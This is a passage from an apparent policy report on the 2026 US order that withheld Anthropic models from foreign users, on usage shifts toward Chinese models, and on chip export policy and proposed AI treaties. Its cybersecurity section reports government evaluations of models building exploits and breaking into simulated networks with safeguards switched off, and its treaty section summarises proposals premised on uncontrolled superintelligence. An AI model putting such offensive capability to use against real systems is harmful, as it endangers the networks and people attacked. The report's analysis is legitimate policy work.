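European politicians reacted within days, and Nolan (2026) collected many of their statements in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the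 United Kingdom.

These politicians wanted European models, and many mentioned Mistral, the French developer. None proposed using Chinese ones. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. That would replace one American supplier with another. American allies seem to have wanted either their own models or a more dependable American supplier.

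There is less evidence of money to back these statements. The European Commission published a large plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order, so it cannot have been a response to the order. The Commission estimated that the plan would need €422 billion of investment over a decade but had not confirmed who would pay. Under the proposed rules, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Four days after the order, Mistral was reported to be in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but those talks had probably begun before the order.

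It may be too early to see a change in budgets. The EU took 14 years from approving its Galileo satellites to opening the service, and a government that decided in June to build its own model would have little to show by December. But AI Frontiers points out that the EU had recently scaled down its plans for large AI computing centres and repeatedly delayed its law on cloud and AI development. European governments had known about their dependence for years without spending enough to end it. The order may have changed that, but statements made in the first week are poor evidence that it did.

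The order also interrupted talks about access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. G7 members then discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Such a scheme might bring models under supply terms like those the United States has set for chips.

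Rival developers responded faster than governments because they had something to sell. Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 and said that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", a clear reference to Anthropic's troubles. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the order. Investors were reacting to the new model as well as to Anthropic's troubles, and the shares had already reached several times their January price.

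*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents the GLM-5.2 launch as one of three responses to the order. The other two came from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, which published an open model built on Qwen models from China's Alibaba, and from the Japanese developer Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser insist that the timing was no coincidence.

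The order probably influenced how these organisations advertised their models, and perhaps which day they released them, but it can hardly have caused the projects. Z.ai could not have trained a leading model in a few days, and Rio's city government published its model only two days after Anthropic received the letter. Both projects must have started while American models were freely available.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that companies and governments would explore European, Canadian and Chinese models until Washington explained its criteria. Kerry, a former US official now at the Brookings Institution, argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the order would make it harder for the administration to export American AI. Both predictions are sensible, but exploring an alternative requires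 little of a company, and most would want a fallback whichever country they bought from.

AI Frontiers expected little short-term harm to Europe. It considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable, and GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout. Few European public services had built American models deeply into their work. AI Frontiers also correctly predicted that access would soon return. Customers who expected the same had little reason to rebuild their software around a Chinese model.

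### Did usage change after the order?

OpenRouter is a website through which software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. It publishes how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) each model handles. Commentators often cite its rankings as proof that the world is turning to Chinese AI. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that in July, Chinese models took all five top places for the first time.

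But Chinese models already had four of the top five places in the first week of June. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported that they had 61 per cent of the platform's usage as early as February, and Minevich's figure for July was "more than 60%". The two sources may have measured usage slightly differently, but their figures show no sign of a large jump between February and July.

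The National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, groups the models on OpenRouter's weekly list by country and adds up their tokens. *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！* (宋, 2026) gives the totals for the last full week before the order, and *中国AI大模型调用量连续七周领跑* (宋, 2026) gives those for the week of the order. In the table, the spring baseline comes from *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai university SUFE, and the later figures come from the Chinese news service Yicai Global. Amounts are in trillions of tokens.

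| Week in 2026 | All models | Chinese models | American models | Chinese share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 48% |
| 1–7 June | 36.1 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 39% |
| 8–14 June (order on the 12th) | 44.6 | 18.4 | 5.7 | 41% |
| 15–21 June | 46.7 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 40% |
| 22–28 June | 46.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 44% |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 53% |

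Usage of Chinese models did not grow faster after 12 June, as it should have if the order had sent users to them. It grew by 27 per cent in the week before the order and by 30 per cent in the week that included it, most of which had passed before the letter arrived. In the first full week afterwards it grew by only 2 per cent, according to *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (宋, 2026). Usage of American models also rose slightly that week. Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that the order did not cover, gained 36 per cent. Some of Fable's users may have moved to it, although the model was only three weeks old and already growing.

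宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, reports that Chinese usage rose by 8 per cent the following week while American usage fell by 26 per cent. This looks more like a shift to China, but one model's exit from the list could account for the entire American fall. The country totals count only the models on the list, which has about nine places. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had been ninth and dropped off, so its remaining usage was no longer counted in the American total. That total fell by 1.51 trillion tokens. Sonnet had handled at most 1.69 trillion the week before, since that was the figure for the eighth model.

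Z.ai's GLM-5.2 joined the list that week with 2.11 trillion tokens. Without it, the Chinese total would have fallen by about 3 per cent. GLM-5.2's usage had risen by 66 per cent in a week, the strongest sign in these figures that a Chinese model benefited from the order. But new models often grow this fast. MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, launched at the start of June and reached 2.5 trillion tokens before the order. It grew by 73 per cent the week after.

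The longer trend is also inconclusive. Between the first week of June and mid-September, usage of the American models on the list rose nearly sevenfold, while usage of the Chinese models rose just over fourfold. By late November, the Chinese models had grown more since June. New releases and price cuts can move these totals by a quarter in a week, so a small effect of the order could easily go unnoticed, though a large and immediate one probably would not.

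### Whom the figures represent

OpenRouter has more than five million developers, according to SUFE, and they choose it because it makes switching between models easy. They would probably react to a cut-off faster than a bank or a ministry would. But OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models run on users' own machines, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Most of the people who lost Fable probably used it through one of those channels.

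The published totals do not show where users live. Americans also lost access to Fable, and a Chinese developer using DeepSeek through OpenRouter is counted the same as a Brazilian one. So even a sharp rise in the use of Chinese models after 12 June would not have shown that foreigners had switched from American suppliers.

Counting tokens also favours cheap models. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50. At those prices, if customers sent 80 per cent of their tokens to DeepSeek and 20 per cent to Fable, DeepSeek would get only about 22 per cent of their spending. Yicai Global says Chinese developers have the traffic but struggle to turn it into revenue, because customers with high-value tasks still pay for foreign models.

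Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open-weight models, is the other common source of figures. It counts downloads, which are only loosely related to use. A company may download a model once and run it for thousands of employees, and an automated system may download the same file every day for testing. Nobody can download Fable, so download rankings cannot show anyone switching from Fable to a Chinese model.

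Neither source would reveal a government that hedges by keeping GLM-5.2 installed while still paying for American models. That hedge would protect the government well against the next order but add almost nothing to the usage figures. Procurement records would show more, but few are public.

### Countries that chose Chinese models anyway

Singapore built its national model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite this, together with the Emirati model K2-Think, as evidence that American denial drives countries to Chinese models. But Singapore turned to Qwen before the June order, at a time when the United States was not withholding models from it. The UAE did face limits on chips, but it could buy the same hosted American models as everyone else.

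Neither could buy a copy of the best American models to adapt. Someone who wants to train a model further on Malay or Arabic text needs its parameters, and Anthropic does not publish them for its leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models but that Chinese companies now lead in them. American firms do therefore withhold something that foreigners want, for their own commercial and safety reasons. Foreigners would still have this reason to choose Qwen even if the American government promised never to repeat the June order.

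Microsoft's reports on the spread of AI find that DeepSeek's share of users is unusually high in countries where American services are barred or scarce, including parts of Africa. This is consistent with the view that a long absence of American products helps Chinese ones, and it is better evidence for that view than anything that happened in June. It is still hard to interpret, because countries under American sanctions tend to have close ties with China anyway. A free chatbot is also attractive wherever people cannot afford a subscription, and in much of Africa DeepSeek's users might otherwise use no AI at all.

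Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China or Hong Kong, so Chinese developers face little American competition at home. But the Chinese government requires developers to register their models and pass a security review, so foreign companies might have a small market share even if they tried to enter.

Price explains more of the general shift away from American models than withholding does. American models' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 72 per cent to 33 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to a count by the research firm Exponential View that 宋 cites. Almost all of that fall came before the order. Exponential View's founder, Azeem Azhar, remarked that simple tasks, such as copying a number from a receipt into a spreadsheet, don't need the most capable models. In November the most-used model on the platform was one of DeepSeek's Flash models, which are built for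 speed and low cost.

### How secure is the Chinese alternative?

A Chinese model's value to a state as a backup depends on how much worse it is than the model the state might lose. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. Gordon considers V4 roughly level with American models from February and March 2026. A lag of a few months makes very little difference for office work.

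The gap matters more in cybersecurity, the field that worried Washington. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the results. One test required models to build working attacks from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. Kimi K3's overall score was 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model.

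In the second test, each model had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full break-ins per ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. A foreign bank that buys Fable 5 gets the version with safeguards, which refuses many requests to look for security flaws, even from people defending their own systems. Kimi K3 may therefore be a better substitute for that bank than the scores suggest, though it would be a much worse one for an organisation with access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. These results are from July, and both Chinese and American developers have released newer models since.

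Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Users can therefore use it to practise defending a network, but criminals can use it just as freely. This makes the security case for orders like the one in June weaker for abilities that open-weight models already have than for those that only the best closed models have.

Users can keep a Chinese model they have already downloaded, but they are less sure of getting the next one. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and scheduled the release of its parameters for 27 July. During such a gap, the Chinese government could tell a company to keep the parameters private, and it may restrict the country's best models, according to reports. Developers could also stop publishing parameters, since giving away a model makes it harder to charge for. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that relying on open-weight models carries more political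 risk than people usually assume.

A user who had already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep it in either case, and could probably rely on it for routine work for a year or two. It would lose its value sooner in cyber defence, because attackers would be using newer models.

The US government also has some influence over how good Chinese models will be, because the leading Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia chips, often rented abroad. If the November 2026 rule on remote access slows development of their next models, foreign users will have a weaker alternative the next time the United States withholds a model.

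## Does selling chips freely keep states with the seller?

If refusing to supply states gives them a reason to look for other suppliers, selling to them freely might keep them as customers. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until it announced his resignation in November 2026, argued this for years. In May 2025 he called American controls on chip sales to China a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, extended the argument to the rest of the world, saying that the United States would win its contest with China if most countries built their AI on American chips and models.

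### Why a first sale might lead to others

A buyer of Nvidia chips writes programs for them and hires engineers who know them, so changing supplier later takes time and money. The same is true for a buyer of Huawei's chips, whose payments also help Huawei develop its next generation of chips. A seller that refuses a customer today may therefore lose that customer permanently.

In the Washington Examiner commentary *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics applies this argument to Huawei's bid in Egypt. Stout expects a first installation to bring trained engineers, maintenance contracts and political ties. Huawei grew this way in telecoms, starting in countries that Western companies had overlooked. But Stout concedes that one bid is weak evidence about export controls as a whole. He proposes faster and more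 predictable licensing, which is much more limited than selling to everyone.

Huang was one of Nvidia's largest shareholders, and the company earns more if it can sell to more countries. Sacks had invested in technology companies and needed ethics waivers to work on AI policy. He had also helped negotiate the Gulf deals, so he was defending his own work. O'Bagy, who wants Congress to enforce the existing chip controls better before it adds new ones, works for TechNet, a technology trade association.

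Think tanks, which have no chips to sell, have made similar arguments. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned that broad controls could weaken American firms' hold on the market, which would leave the government with less power to influence AI through chips. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which takes a hard line on China, supported promoting exports to secure the American lead.

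The claim that sales lost to Huawei fund its next chip is weak for buyers outside China. At Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 a chip, the 2,008 chips Huawei offered Egypt would bring in about $40 million. Huawei spent roughly $25 billion on research and development in 2024, so the sale would cover less than a day of that spending. Huawei also has more orders than it can fill, so each chip it sells to Egypt is one it cannot sell in China. The claim is stronger for sales to China, which provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. But Beijing now limits those sales too.

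### What it takes to move from CUDA to CANN

CUDA is the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. It lets them write kernels, small programs that run on the chip itself, and includes libraries of ready-made kernels for common operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia released it in 2007 and has improved it ever since. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN, which cannot run kernels written for CUDA.

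Most AI developers never write a kernel. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which picks the kernels for them, and Huawei supplies an adapter that lets PyTorch use CANN. Moving a model then goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers install the adapter and change the lines of code that name the chip.
2. They look for operations that CANN lacks or runs slowly, and write new kernels for them if necessary.
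3. If the model is spread over many chips, they replace Nvidia's software for passing data between chips with Huawei's.
4. They check the results against the original, because the two kinds of chip can round numbers differently and small errors may build up.
5. They adjust the program until it runs fast enough, which can take longer than everything else.

A ministry that runs a popular open-weight model can skip most of this if Huawei or the model's developer has already done it. The Washington Examiner commentary cites GLM-5.3, a model from China's Z.ai that runs efficiently on Chinese hardware. A company training a new model has to do every step, and its program must then run for weeks on thousands of chips without failing. DeepSeek gave up on Ascend at this stage and went back to Nvidia.

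Ported software may still run slowly. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's 910C to perform about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, although the two chips' specifications are closer than that. Immature software is probably part of the reason.

The cost of porting software from CUDA to Huawei's chips depends mostly on the program and only a little on the number of chips. Suppose porting takes 20 engineers a year and costs $4 million, and each Huawei chip is $5,000 cheaper. Switching then saves money for anyone who needs more than 800 chips. These figures are invented, but they suggest that porting costs do less to keep large buyers with Nvidia than one might think. Large buyers stay partly because Huawei could not supply enough chips. Many small buyers run standard models and have little to port. CUDA probably matters most to developers who train their own models,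 and few outside states have many such developers. Porting should also get cheaper as AI models write more of the code, since a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the same answers as the old one.

The case for selling freely is also somewhat inconsistent, because it assumes that CUDA ties buyers tightly enough for sales now to keep them later, but loosely enough for a few months without licences to drive them to Huawei. The argument works best for states that have bought few chips from anyone, because they have no software to move and the first supplier gets the advantage. That describes much of Africa, but not the Gulf or Malaysia's commercial data centres.

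### What the seller gives up

A buyer keeps the chips it has installed, so the seller's power depends on the chips it has yet to deliver. If a state wants 30,000 chips and gets them all at once, the seller can only threaten to withhold future upgrades. If the state gets 10,000 a year, the seller can still withhold the other 20,000 after the first delivery.

The United States keeps some of this power under its agreement with Qatar. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may receive 100,000 of them. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, so two thirds of the chips would remain under American control after delivery. Those companies could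 cut off a customer within hours if the US government ordered it. The conditions cover physical and remote access and require checks on customers, and the department says it will monitor compliance. It has authorised these chips but has not announced any shipments.

Some chips sold to outside states also end up with barred buyers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread. In April 2026 Congress was considering a Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips stay where the licence requires. If verification worked, it would remove one of the stronger objections to generous supply, but it would not stop a buyer from complying with the location rules while ignoring the seller on everything else.

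Critics of generous supply also doubt it is necessary, since Huawei has so few chips to offer. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large cluster of AI chips outside China. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese rivals. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which wrote many of the controls, so he too has an interest in defending his record.

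His argument is mainly against selling to China, and it has less force against selling to Kenya or Malaysia. A government can refuse to sell to China and still supply other countries, as CNAS (2025) recommended to the Commerce Department. It wanted the United States to promote AI exports to those countries while restricting the chipmaking equipment that China would need to compete there. Huang wanted to sell to China and to other countries, but the reasons for each are quite different, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

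### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration acted on the case for selling in July 2025, when an executive order told the Commerce Department to promote exports of a "full stack" of American AI, meaning chips, data systems, models, security and applications together. The department invited consortia of companies to put together packages that American diplomats would offer to foreign governments from a "menu". Packages cannot include Chinese companies or technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

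The US AI exports program started slowly, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Companies could apply from April 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) counts 78 applications. On 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia. Only 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them, because several lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). By then the department had also renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

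Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the chosen packages get diplomatic support, faster reviews of export licences and priority when the government refers projects for federal financing. These benefits do not include customer orders. A second track opened on 30 November for companies that have a particular deal in mind and want to supply only part of the stack.

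There appear to be no public reports of chips delivered under the programme by early December 2026. Its first partnership is between the South Korean retailer Shinsegae and the American developer Reflection AI, which signed a memorandum in March and plan a 250-megawatt data centre (The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026)). The department announced the Qatar agreement separately and did not present it as part of the programme.

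South Korea was an odd place to begin because it is a close ally whose companies already buy American technology. Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) uses the project to argue that the US government may be taking credit for deals that companies would have made anyway. The call for proposals named no target countries and explained its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. A harder problem, according to the same article, is that the states where China is a real competitor most want to hedge, so a package designed to make leaving difficult is hard to sell to them. The coercion model of Clayton and colleagues predicts much the same reluctance.

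The US government's other decisions have not helped. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported, on the day the consortia were chosen, that the same department was imposing licence requirements on five more countries. A US diplomat in Jakarta or Brasília would have had to offer the menu and explain the new restrictions in the same week.

The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models damaged the programme's message more obviously. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares it to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance that year. President Obama assured Americans that one of the surveillance programmes did not apply to them, which alarmed everyone else. Kerry thinks the June order similarly treated allies as adversaries, and notes that 46 countries were already putting public money into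 some 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which aim to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

It is harder to say whether the order lost the programme any customers. The 78 applications came in by 30 June, less than three weeks after the order, but they came from American companies that wanted to sell and don't show whether foreigners wanted to buy. Most of the consortia had also probably started work before the order. Kerry's criticism is plausible but untested, since the programme has no published sales from before June to compare with later ones.

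### Do buyers of American chips give up Chinese technology?

In the Gulf, G42 removed its Huawei servers and Humain promised never to buy any, both in order to get American chips. This shows that buyers will accept giving up Huawei as a condition of sale. It isn't evidence of lock-in, because it doesn't show whether owning Nvidia chips makes Chinese technology less attractive.

Where the United States set no such condition, buyers mostly kept both American and Chinese suppliers. Huawei's equipment in Emirati phone networks, DeepSeek's models at Saudi Aramco and Alibaba's Qwen in Singapore are all used alongside American chips.

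Malaysia is the closest case to a test of free supply. Its companies bought many Nvidia chips before the licence requirement, and the government still considered Huawei for its own AI programme. This is evidence against the idea that selling chips to a country's companies wins over its government. It is weaker evidence on whether CUDA keeps buyers with Nvidia, because the government's programme was new and had no CUDA software to move.

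Chip sales seem to do least to protect American models. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024, and their share has risen since then even though Nvidia dominated the chip market outside China. These models run well on Nvidia hardware, so a ministry that buys American chips also gets the best hardware for running DeepSeek or Qwen. Buying one layer of the "full stack" therefore does not tie a state to the others in the way the programme's designers hoped.

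Buyers can also leave an American supplier they already depend on. France hosted its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, but moved it to a French company after years of argument over whether the US government could access the data. Just Security treats the move as a warning about dependence that governments find politically embarrassing. It can also be read as evidence that leaving is hard, since it took years and few other customers have followed.

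Most buyers of AI chips have stayed with Nvidia, but it is unclear whether this is because of loyalty, software lock-in or the lack of any alternative available in quantity. Chinese companies come closest to having a choice, and several took Nvidia's H200s when both governments let them, but the H200 is also faster than the Chinese alternatives, which could explain their choice. The answer may become clearer once Huawei has chips to spare, perhaps around 2030. Huang will have been right about lock-in if states with years of CUDA code then turn down an Ascend chip that is cheaper and equally good.

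### Customers who disagree with the seller

American officials have hoped to gain more than sales. In a statement from the International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce responsible for the export programme, said he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values". There is little sign that states that buy American technology also adopt American values.

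Europe is the longest-running example. American companies kept most of the European cloud market after Snowden's disclosures, but European governments were not especially cooperative. Kerry recalls that the EU's highest court twice struck down the arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and that resentment of American technology companies contributed to the growth of European digital regulation. Dependence on American suppliers may even have caused some of that regulation, because a government has more reason to regulate a foreign company that its citizens cannot do without.

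Twenty-four governments have signed the declaration of the American-led Pax Silica partnership, but this is weak evidence that buying chips turns states into allies. Many of them were American allies or partners long before they needed AI chips, and the declaration is about securing supply, which is in buyers' own interest. Nobody appears to have measured whether a state that buys more American chips moves closer to American positions on other issues.

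The conditions in the chip deals suggest why the effect would be small. Qatar has to control who enters its data centres and who uses them. American officials can check this and hold back the next shipment if Qatar fails to comply. The published terms do not cover how Qatar should regulate AI or vote in international bodies. To get such commitments, a seller would have to write them into the contract and be willing to lose the sale, and a supplier that has decided to sell as much as possible is unwilling to do that.

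## Would denial bring states into an AI agreement?

Some researchers want suppliers to take that risk and sell advanced AI chips only to states that also limit AI development at home. The resulting agreement would work like a club whose members can buy chips. Many buyers have accepted conditions to get chips, but much lighter ones than these researchers propose.

### What members would give up

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects human extinction if developers build AI far more capable than humans before learning to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require members to ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for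 its V3 model. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approved them in writing. Members would declare every group of linked chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and let inspectors check how its owner uses it. They would also restrict research on better AI chips and more efficient training.

The draft treaty covers much smaller amounts of computing power than American supply terms do. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its threshold for "significant" computing power at about 47 times the treaty's limit for unmonitored chips, and it applies only to data centres that rent that much to companies from China and similar countries. The treaty also limits the total memory of unmonitored chips to 1,280 gigabytes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up more than twice that at one byte per parameter. Under the treaty, a ministry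 that ran Kimi K3 on its own machines, as insurance against losing American models, would therefore have to open those machines to foreign inspectors.

In November 2025, the United States authorised up to 35,000 chips for the UAE's G42 and published no limit on what G42 could train with them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. Even if G42's chips were no faster than H100s, 35,000 of them working together without losses would need about eight hours. A government might gladly remove some Huawei servers to get such chips but refuse to promise never to use them for a training run of that size.

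Compliance with supply terms is also easier to check than compliance with a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI computing by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who is using many chips, and identity checks on customers need only some engineering. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Until then, treaty members would probably have to rely on inspectors in their data centres.

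An agreement makes the participation condition harder to meet, because states must give up more for chips that are worth no more to them. Many states would lose little at first by promising not to train large models, since they have never trained one. France and the UAE, whose companies do train their own, would lose much more. In a separate post on countries that stay outside an agreement, MIRI calls it vital that those with very large numbers of advanced chips join. These countries gain the most from continued supply but may also lose the most from the limits, so offering chips could do little to persuade the countries whose membership matters most.

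A government that fears advanced AI may want limits even without the threat of denial, but it might still not sign an agreement. A small state benefits from American and Chinese restraint whether or not it joins, and its own signature barely changes the risk, so it may prefer to let others accept the limits. Nordhaus designed his climate clubs to solve this problem. Denial would probably work best on such governments, which agree with the aim but need a further reason to sign.

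### Four ways to tie chips to restraint

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, follows the nuclear model most closely. Each government would regulate large training runs at home, and a new International AI Agency would check that it did. The parties to a "Secure Chips Agreement" would export large quantities of the best chips to any state that passed. Other states would lose access to the newest chips but could still buy ordinary ones. Belfield thinks only a few producers need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects the threat of losing access to last because stockpiled AI chips are soon out of date.

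Belfield admits that large importers without effective rules, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, "could chafe" if the producers limited their supply. He replies that exclusion need not be permanent. If a state comes into compliance, the participating states "can reassess", and even China could regain some access by giving verifiable assurances. This approach is better than the flat refusals that sent Jordan to Chinese drone makers, but Gulf planners would notice that a promise to reassess is weaker than a promise to supply.

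Belfield expects China to stay out of the agreement, at least at first. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, but argues that existing controls already do, and that independence from foreign supply is years if not decades away. Huawei's small output supports this argument for now, but the argument will be much weaker if Huawei reaches the upper end of Epoch AI's projection for 2030.

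O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, tries harder to attract poorer states. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and together keep chips, cloud computing and dangerous models from states that might undercut them. Most states willing to do this could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether that includes non-democracies. Poorer members could choose among subsidised access to models, computing capacity, technical help and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to both chips and models.

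O'Keefe takes the danger of a rival bloc more seriously than Belfield does. China may offer poorer countries technology with fewer conditions, so the shared benefits have to be generous enough to compete. If China builds an independent chip industry, O'Keefe thinks the plan would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) aims denial at a much smaller group, "terrorist groups and small pariah states". Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient of each chip, and firms with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale. Chips could also switch themselves off if taken into an unauthorised country. A state outside this group would keep its access to chips and mainly have to prevent smuggling, which it has its own reasons to do. That is closer to accepting terms of supply than to joining an AI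 agreement, so states would need less inducement to do it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that governments will deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seems aimed at it. A state could use the same threat to demand inspections. If the paper is right, the most powerful states might accept some limits for a reason that has little to do with chip supply, which is fear that their data centres will be attacked.

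MIRI addresses the problem of a rival bloc by putting China in charge alongside the United States. The two countries would form the first executive council, each with a veto, and other states could join the treaty under them. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. In its post on outsiders, MIRI also proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters and subjecting non-members to import bans on AI services and possibly sanctions. A state that came close to building a prohibited system could face sabotage. Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to any of this.

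### Pax Silica

The United States already leads a club concerned with AI, Pax Silica, which seven countries founded in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the founders as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. More countries joined around the time of a summit in Washington in June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) names the Netherlands, Germany and Greece as new members and lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama as due to sign that week. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories, presumably including the European Union.

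The signatories promised little. They agreed to cooperate on screening investments, protecting sensitive technology and building trusted networks and data centres, according to the full declaration printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. A milder *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website omits the original's reference to "countries or entities of concern", perhaps to make signing easier for governments that did not want to offend China. Neither version limits AI training or provides for inspections.

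Chip access can only have been a small part of the appeal of joining. The signatories say that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but this doesn't commit any of them to deliver it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, members also get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia could already buy American chips easily. The United States imposed a licence requirement on Singapore in November 2026 even though it was a founding member. The UAE got easier access after joining, but BIS gave other reasons for that.

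The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), when the American order of 12 June still kept Europeans from using Anthropic's Fable 5. The denial did not stop the EU from joining an American-led club, but it probably did not cause the EU to join either, since the Commission is unlikely to have made the decision in 13 days.

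ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible results so far and warns that the effort will fail without clear benefits for partners. The membership figures are therefore evidence that governments will sign an undemanding declaration for modest and uncertain benefits. They give very little indication of whether the same governments would accept inspectors.

A second text from June 2026, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, runs counter to an AI agreement. Its signatories supported a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and wider access to computing power. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. ITIF counts 35 signatories, ten more than for the main declaration. These governments could still accept limits later, but the United States is not asking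 them to. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, told reporters that official policy was to do "whatever it takes to win the AI race", according to Lokmat Times. A government with that policy is unlikely to use its power over chips to negotiate limits that would also slow its own companies.

### Three possible memberships

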